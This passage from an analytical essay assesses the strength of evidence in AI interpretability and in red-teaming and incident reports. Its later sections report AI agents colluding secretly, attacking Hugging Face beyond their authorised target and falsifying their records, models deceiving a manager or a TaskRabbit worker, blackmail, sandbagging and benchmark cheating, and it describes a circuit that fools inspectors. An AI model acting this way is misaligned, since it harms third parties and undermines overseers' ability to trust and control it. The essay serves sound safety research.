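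### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, or a single unit of the network (a neuron), a researcher usually takes a collection of texts, reads the ten or twenty passages that activate it most strongly, and labels their common theme. This process involves selection at several points. The strongest passages may be unrepresentative, and the researcher can see only how the feature responds to texts in the collection. Several descriptions usually fit the same passages ("legal", "formal", "long sentences"), and the researcher picks one. Researchers also tend to publish the features that were easy to label neatly.

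People also read more into a label than the passages support. The passages are evidence of what activates the feature, but people soon take a label like "legal language" to mean that the model uses the feature when it deals with law, which is a claim about what the feature does.

### Maps that barely depended on the model

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient

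E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

where x is the image and S is the network's score for a class such as "bird". A pixel is bright on the map if a small change in it would change the score a lot. Other methods modify this calculation to get cleaner pictures. Visual appeal often guided the choice between them, so a map that outlined the bird passed for a good explanation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed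 even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM also failed.

With two other methods, the maps still looked right after several rounds of randomisation because the outline of the bird survived. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed.

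If a method would outline the bird whatever the network had learned, its map has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any claim about what the network learned, however convincing it looks. One test for this is to change the network's weights and see whether the map changes, but passing proves much less than failing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own maps changed a good deal and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't show that, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

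Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed such failures on a wider habit of trusting intuition. They argued that researchers too rarely check whether a method reflects real properties of the model, or whether the examples shown represent the phenomenon. A vivid picture can make people feel that they understand, even if the picture is inaccurate. The paper also cites experiments with users, including one in which people who saw saliency maps got no better at predicting a network's answers and another in which they improved only slightly.

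Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition but to turn it into a hypothesis that could fail. For example, a researcher who labels a feature "legal language" could predict beforehand that it will be active on statutes and court rulings but not on equally formal business letters. If the letters activate it too, the label is wrong or at least too narrow.

### A neuron with three meanings

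In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied the labelling procedure to BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set had a clear theme, so anyone who used only one collection would have accepted its theme as the neuron's meaning.

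To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top examples or random ones.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
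| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning, because top examples for random directions show patterns about as often. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.82, or about 1. Comparing with random sentences instead gives 0.80 / 0.14, or nearly 6, which makes the pattern look like good evidence. A lineup for a feature should therefore take its null sets from random directions.

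Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so those furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours that share a theme. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a new collection has different neighbours with a different theme. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

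Some of the meanings may still be real. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested. For the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections together, the share was 7.4%. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. A label that a developer bases on web pages may therefore not apply when the same feature is active in a coding agent's transcript.

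### Visualisations that can be faked

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a unit in an image model responds to. A program starts from random noise and keeps changing it until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to the network can make that image show almost anything.

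One method that Geirhos and colleagues used adds a small "fooling circuit" to the network. The circuit includes a classifier that tells natural photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation, with 99.5% accuracy. If a unit responds to feathers, the circuit passes on its signal for photographs but substitutes the signal from a doughnut unit during visualisation. An auditor would see a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in real photographs. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy dropped only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly the same picture, without any loss of accuracy.

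The circuit works because a network can distinguish an inspection from ordinary use, much as a language model may recognise a test. Geirhos and colleagues consider deliberate fooling a proof of concept that may rarely be plausible in practice, and they are more concerned about ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the unit detects in real cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. They found that unmanipulated networks process visualisations largely along different paths from natural images. They still regard visualisation as a useful tool, but think nobody can guarantee its reliability without already knowing a lot about the network.

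### Reading the whole range of activations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic handled several of these problems well in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small, one-layer language model and studied 4,096 of the autoencoder's features to see whether the features were easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many neurons look coherent at the top of their activation range and incoherent lower down, so they divided each range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, working blind and using a written scoring guide. The median score was 12 for the feature intervals and 0 for the neuron intervals, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A second rater from outside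 the team would have strengthened the evidence, but the scoring guide, the blinding and the sampling address most of the usual objections to eyeballed examples.

The team also examined a few features in more detail and stated that it had cherry-picked them because they were easy to analyse. One responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Someone who read only the passages that activated the feature most strongly would have thought it almost perfectly specific to Arabic.

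The Arabic feature also misses some Arabic. In the sampled passages, it was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two general forms of this problem. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a broader one in some cases. Either way, the information can be present when the feature is inactive. A developer that reports in a system card that the "deception" feature was inactive would therefore need to show that no other feature was representing deception.

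### Features from random networks

Bricken and colleagues also ran a null comparison, in which they shuffled the weights of their small model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features responded to a single word, such as "nature", and the rest made little sense to them. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

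The comparison was less clear in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, had a language model label 100 features from each, and scored the labels with an automated test. In many settings, the labels from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance when they fed the model pure noise in place of words, so the test does respond to some differences in what the model is given.

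A feature may be responding to the structure of the text, because words are rare, distinct events and even a random network can pass that structure on to its activations. A label such as "the word 'nature'" can then be entirely accurate without describing anything the model learned. But Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. Features of trained models became more abstract in later layers, while those of randomised models did not and mostly responded to one word or a few. In the smallest models, the scores also separated trained from random networks fairly well, which agrees with the earlier result from Anthropic.

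In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. One version fixed the directions of the features at random, another fixed the patterns that determine when a feature is active, and a third let the directions move only within a set distance of their random starting points. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The team also read the passages by hand and found convincing themes among the best features, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

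The comparison is less damning than it sounds. The version that came closest in interpretability could turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here are almost always close to perpendicular, so a 37-degree turn towards a meaningful direction is a lot of learning. When the activation patterns were fixed completely at random, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

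Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of them, and the best found 43%. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but they found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. A developer looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour may therefore be looking for a feature that its autoencoder never learned.

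### Picking features out of thousands

A large dictionary also gives researchers many chances to find a match by luck. If none of an autoencoder's 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,640 of them. A researcher could then pick the ten that look best and give a plausible explanation for each.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by giving every feature a "knockoff". This is an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations as the original but no information of its own about sentiment. A regression then predicts the sentiment of each text from the originals and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

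W = |β of the original| − |β of the copy|

where β is the weight that the regression gives to it. A feature with no bearing on sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore indicates how many of the winners were merely lucky. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the method chooses the smallest margin t for which

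(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The resulting margin was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded their copies by at least that much. The formula implies that no more than 11 fell short of their copies by as much.

Enkhbayar interprets the result too generously in two places. The paper suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 features are false, but the guarantee applies to the average over many uses of the method, and any one list may contain more. The paper also describes the other 75% of the 512 as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature can fail the test because the sample was too small or because another feature carries the same information.

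The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, although sparse features are usually zero. The 512 features are also under 2% of the dictionary and were chosen because they are active, so the test excluded rare ones. Still, "129 of 512, by this rule" gives readers a denominator and a selection rule, unlike a gallery of ten attractive features. The result establishes that the features carry information about sentiment, but not that anyone has labelled them correctly or that the model uses them.

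### Testing a label

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label in three levels. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. It is moderate if the label predicts where the feature will and won't be active in new passages. It is stronger if the label also survives testing on "hard negatives", passages that resemble the active ones but lack the labelled property, and if it distinguishes the feature from similar features.

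The difference between moderate and stronger support can be large. Suppose a feature responds to legal language, but someone labels it "formal writing". They test the label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, five of which are formal. The label correctly classifies all 50 active passages and 45 of the others, so it scores 95%. If they replace the random passages with 50 formal ones unrelated to law, the label misclassifies all of them and scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

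The 2026 work that the survey covers includes a test of whether a label fits unrelated features equally well ("descriptive collision"), AI agents that run their own experiments on a label, and inputs designed to break the label. Such checks are worth making even when a feature is plainly useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked at the features that best predicted the answers in a range of classification tasks. Some had incorrect automatic labels, and others seemed unrelated to the task's meaning.

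### What an intervention adds

Even a perfect label describes only when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers change it and see how the model's output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer.

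The team built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and used it to draw a graph of which features influenced which. The graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", with a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph described the replacement, it was only a hypothesis about the real model. The team then suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

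This is much better evidence than a set of passages that fit the labels, because the result would be very surprising if the labels were wrong. Only suppressing "Texas" and getting a different answer would be weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a model can change its answer, but damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit.

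Activation patterns can't replace such an experiment. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a proof of this. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation x. Natural prompts reveal F only at the activations they produce. Now consider a different function,

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of those activations and ζ is perpendicular to all the differences between them. On every natural prompt, G and F are equal, so any score computed from natural prompts comes out the same for both. But if an intervention pushes the activation in the direction of ζ, the two functions can respond in completely different ways. No score of that kind can tell a researcher which one the model computes. The model's gradients can, and they take only one extra pass through the network for each prompt.

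The problem also occurs in practice. Guo and colleagues removed single features from four combinations of model and autoencoder. When removing a feature had an effect, predictions from gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from activation patterns did so in only 17–35%. Their example is the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they chose this example after the main analysis, so it adds no further support for the rates.

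Interventions need controls of their own. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the model's activations with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy. If h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and D holds the directions of the features, the researcher should use

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

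which adds only the edit and leaves the reconstruction error where it was. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how selective a removal is by dividing the drop in the targeted feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the removal did no more to its target than to everything else.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics model, uses such controls to define its labels for features. A feature that correlates with a concept is only a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it survives tests against matched controls. To count as "causal", its effect on a particular output must also be large enough, exceed the effects of the controls and be specific to the target concept. The criteria are numerical and fixed, so a feature can't earn a stronger label just because its examples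 look good.

A successful intervention can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. A toy version has two units. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is always zero in normal use. A prompt with the concept gives the activation (1, 0), and a prompt without it gives (0, 0). A researcher picks the direction that combines both units equally and copies the part of the activation along that direction from the first prompt to the second, which gives (½, ½). The output changes because the second unit is now active, which never happens in normal use. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction to act on the concept.

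Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, though they grant that the examples have helped the field. Whoever is right about the definition, the toy case shows that an intervention proves what a feature can do to the output, but that establishing its role in normal use takes further evidence. An intervention can also miss a feature that the model does use. If the model has two routes to an answer, removing a feature on one of them may change nothing.

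### The case for looking first

Lindsey and colleagues argue that if researchers responded to these failures by skipping the looking and going straight to measurements, they would leave out the hardest part, which is thinking of the right hypothesis. Simple tools can often test an idea once somebody has it, but a metric fixed in advance can measure only what its designers thought of.

Their best example concerns poetry. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", and it ended the line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme when it reached the last word. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect on the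 final word.

The team also examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. They expected features for these biases to be active when a bias was relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

These are good examples of discovery, but they don't show how often inspection finds something that other methods would miss. Lindsey and colleagues did not register their expectations beforehand or run a blinded comparison, and they call their answer subjective. They also grant that a program could search automatically for some details, such as where in the text something happens. The argument from speed is easier to check. They report that when their tools work, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments.

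Inspecting model internals is defensible as a way to suggest hypotheses. If an intervention confirms what the researchers saw, inspection can also support a claim that something happened at least once, such as that this model planned a rhyme in this poem. It doesn't justify claims about how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues state that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. They found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or their tools missed the planning.

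The defence also doesn't cover claims that something is absent, which are the ones a safety case usually needs. Suppose a model has a dangerous hidden process, and the method would reveal it on a quarter of prompts. A quarter is generous, since even the successful analyses captured only a small part of what the model was doing. If the team examines one prompt and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for "no such process" is at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. A ratio of 1.33 would raise an assessor's confidence from 0.70 to about 0.76. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" in a safety case.

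If the method's failures were independent, ten prompts would raise the ratio to nearly 18. But if the autoencoder has no feature for the process, the team will miss it on every prompt, and the ratio will stay at 1. A developer can estimate this risk as it would for any other reader, by giving the team models with planted hidden goals and counting how many it finds.

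## What is reading transcripts worth in red-teaming and incident reports?

Red teams and incident investigators work mainly with transcripts. Red teams try to cause failures, and investigators start from failures that have already happened, so their transcripts can prove that a failure is possible but are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Successful and unsuccessful attacks

Suppose a red team asks a model for instructions for a dangerous weapon, rewording the request until it gets them on the 400th attempt. That one success refutes the claim that the model never gives such instructions, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does. The rate could be far below 1 in 400 among ordinary users, who aren't trying to get around the safeguards, and far above it among attackers, who may succeed at once by copying the successful wording. The team can run that wording another 100 times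 to find out how reliably it works, but to estimate the rate in ordinary use it would need a random sample of ordinary use.

If the red team finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness that existed. Suppose it has probability h of finding a particular weakness in each hour of work. After t hours without success, the likelihood ratio for "this weakness does not exist" is

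1 / (1 − h)ᵗ

| Team | Chance of finding the weakness per hour | Hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2% | 8 | about 1.2 |
| Skilled | 2% | 200 | about 57 |
| Unskilled | 0.1% | 200 | about 1.2 |
| Skilled, without the necessary access | 0% | 200 | 1 |

In the last row, the weakness might appear only when somebody fine-tunes the model, while the team could only chat with it. If a developer reports only that a red team spent 200 hours and found nothing, a reader who thinks the team is as likely to be skilled as unskilled should use a ratio of about 2.4. Even the ratio of 57 applies only to weaknesses that a skilled team would find at that rate, and the model may have subtler ones.

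Automated attacks need the same details. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as they processed up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). An agent that gives up after one million may have failed only because it stopped too early. In another case the paper cites, installing missing software packages was enough to improve an agent's results on a cybersecurity test by 10%.

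### What red teams disclose

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers. The red teams differed widely in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, their resources, their methods and what they disclosed afterwards. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater".

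Disclosure has since improved in some areas. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on whether AI models scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want, and found that many papers publish code and transcripts and most state how often the behaviour occurred. Some researchers also volunteer the limits of their work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, opened a note on Claude Sonnet 3.7 by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than its standard for a paper. In the supplement to *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

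A reader can use this information to limit the claim to models under pressure with no good alternative. To judge how easily blackmail arises even under those conditions, the reader would also need to know how many scenarios the researchers tried before settling on this one.

### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with an earlier attempt to teach apes language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But she would have made the same signs if she were only naming the water and the bird separately. The researchers had recorded the most impressive cases without working out how often such combinations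 would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that apes could use language. He recorded every exchange between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, so that impressive examples could be judged against the full record. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

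Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some claims about AI. Their best-known example is from the GPT-4 system card. The model reportedly got a worker from the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, by pretending to be blind. Later accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how far the researcher encouraged the lie.

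They make three further criticisms. First, many studies lack a control condition. In one paper on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which could just show that models follow instructions. Second, many studies lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. If researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to shut down, and it sometimes carries on, it may only be responding inconsistently to contradictory instructions. Third, researchers say that a model "wants" or "pretends" when they haven't ruled out simpler explanations. The critics recommend publishing the frequency and circumstances of a behaviour alongside any striking example.

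They also answer the objection that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. Their example is a tennis player who calls a good serve out. From a single call, nobody can tell whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake, or predict the next call. This is right about predictions, but a red team that only wants to refute the claim that a model never misbehaves doesn't need to know the cause. Their case for control conditions is therefore much stronger for claims about why a model misbehaves than for claims that it has misbehaved.

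Another objection is that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how people assess the evidence for it. Both sides can be right, because a developer can judge the evidence weak and still delay a release if the delay would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

They concede more to the objection that AI changes quickly. Chimpanzees in 1985 had much the same abilities as in 1975, whereas a study of an AI model that includes every possible control may be out of date by the time it is published. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, but think the field has favoured speed too much.

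Single transcripts did support some claims in this literature. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested a model that managed a fictional stock portfolio. The model was under pressure to perform when it received an insider tip, and in some runs its written reasoning included a plan to hide the real basis of a trade from its manager. The researchers presented this as "an existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely it was in practice. Their example is good evidence that a model can deceive in this way without being told to. It can't show that the model has a lasting wish to deceive, or that it would do the same in a real bank.

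The GPT-4 example supports less. If the account is accurate, the model wrote a convincing lie to a person. Without the prompts, the account isn't evidence that the model came up with the plan.

### Logs that overturned a score

Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the insider-trading study. He later worked with two of its critics, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, on the paper by Kirgis and colleagues. In it, they argue for systematically studying logs, the full records of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs, and give four principles for doing so.

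1. Choose a validity target, which is the inference to be checked. It may be that a score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real use, or that the agent acted safely.
2. Confirm that the logs cover what the target requires. Nobody can decide whether an agent broke its instructions without having all of them.
3. Write a rubric, a set of rules for labelling each log, and compare the labels with human judgements, if possible on logs that played no part in writing the rubric.
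4. Relate the labels to the outcomes. If agents cheat only in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating doesn't inflate the score.

How much evidence is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main concern is missing incidents. Estimating how much a behaviour affects success requires controlling both misses and false alarms.

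Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps, from defining the purpose and preparing the logs to validating the AI reader and using its results. They suggest reading transcripts of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. When an AI reader reports only the problems it finds, they want people to also check some of the transcripts it did not flag. They would use individual examples only to communicate a result established by other means.

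Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did relatively worse. Two AI judges then read the logs of failed runs and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault, and people checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database, a tool or the grading.

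The benchmark's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to pass five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged 1.6% on those tasks. The corrected average may be too high, though, because searching only failed runs misses any that passed by mistake, which would lower the score.

An independent check by a team at Amazon supports the main finding. The team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had identified (a kappa of 0.64). The AI judges were much less selective. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 but wrongly flagged nine. Without the human check, the evaluators would have thrown out many good tasks.

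Reading the logs also uncovered a difference between two models with about equal scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline would want to know about a gap that large.

Kirgis and colleagues collect other cases in which someone corrected a score after reading the logs or checking the grading:

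- A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks.
- Agents looked up the answers to cybersecurity challenges in articles online, so their scores overstated their skill.
- Agents on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, found later versions of the code in the project's history, where the bug was already fixed.

A propensity test can fail in the same way. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path with the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested.

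In each of these cases, reading a few logs was enough to show that something was wrong with a score, but correcting the score required checking every task or run.

### An incident with too much to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a much larger exercise in reading transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

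METR disclosed far more about its method than most red teams do. It took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from the text. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. It also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

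OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An estimate from this set of how many agents took part in the attack would have been far too high, because the search had selected for agents that did. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

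OpenAI next supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a text search for the board's address in ExploitGym runs from the week of the attack. Some were already in the first set, so METR had about 1,300 in all. METR drew another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, but this error hardly affects the result.) If one message in 100 has no known author, the 95% lower bound on coverage is about 95%.

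This was a good test because it measured how complete the set was instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that it was nearly complete. But METR drew the messages from the board, so the test could not detect agents that joined the attack without posting there. METR looked for communication elsewhere and found some, which it judged to be a small minority.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. When one of those agents submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive.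 GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read transcripts competently even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for a specific behaviour is easier than carrying out a long task. METR's experience doesn't contradict this, since its readers also had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents were doing and decide which events mattered. That work is closer to investigating than to grading, and nobody had measured how well the model did it.

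People made mistakes too when they had little context. METR's researchers first thought a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, then learned from more transcripts that it was the name of an agent. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, so someone could read a transcript accurately and still be wrong about what had happened.

METR warns that it could not check some of its anecdotes by hand. In one, other agents urged an agent to sacrifice its own task to get information for the group. The agent's written reasoning ended with a decision to do so, but METR was unsure whether anyone had confirmed that it did.

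### Existence, frequency and motive

METR's conclusions depend on this evidence to very different degrees.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents communicated without permission and attacked Hugging Face | Very strong |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Strong |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Moderate for the exact figure, strong for "hundreds" |
| No agent tried to alert a human | Moderate |
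| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Moderate |
| Agents in other settings would behave like this | Weak |

The existence claim doesn't depend on any single transcript. Messages on the board match the actions of the agents that wrote them, and Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out is consistent with the transcripts. The incident also weakens the objection that models misbehave only in stories written to provoke them, because the agents targeted a real company and their instructions allowed each of them to use only the specified weakness. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server.

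An AI classifier produced the figure of 700, and METR gives no error rates for it. If the classifier caught 90% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents, the true number would be about 750. If it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 20%, the number would be about 610, so hundreds of agents took part in either case.

The share of agents that represents depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but these agents were already working with others on ways to cheat. Among all agents that used the board, nearly 60% joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which may never have found the board. If there were 20,000, only 3.5% attacked Hugging Face.

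None of these percentages is a good estimate for another occasion, because the agents influenced one another. If the correlation is a modest 0.2, the correction for related transcripts reduces 1,200 agents on one board to the equivalent of about five independent ones. METR's agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

The claim that no agent tried to alert a human rests on another AI search of all the transcripts. The search returned ten hits. Between three and six were real cases of an agent considering the idea, and none of those agents acted on it. METR didn't measure how many cases the search would miss, but a search that found passing thoughts about alerting someone would probably also find an actual attempt, so the result deserves some weight.

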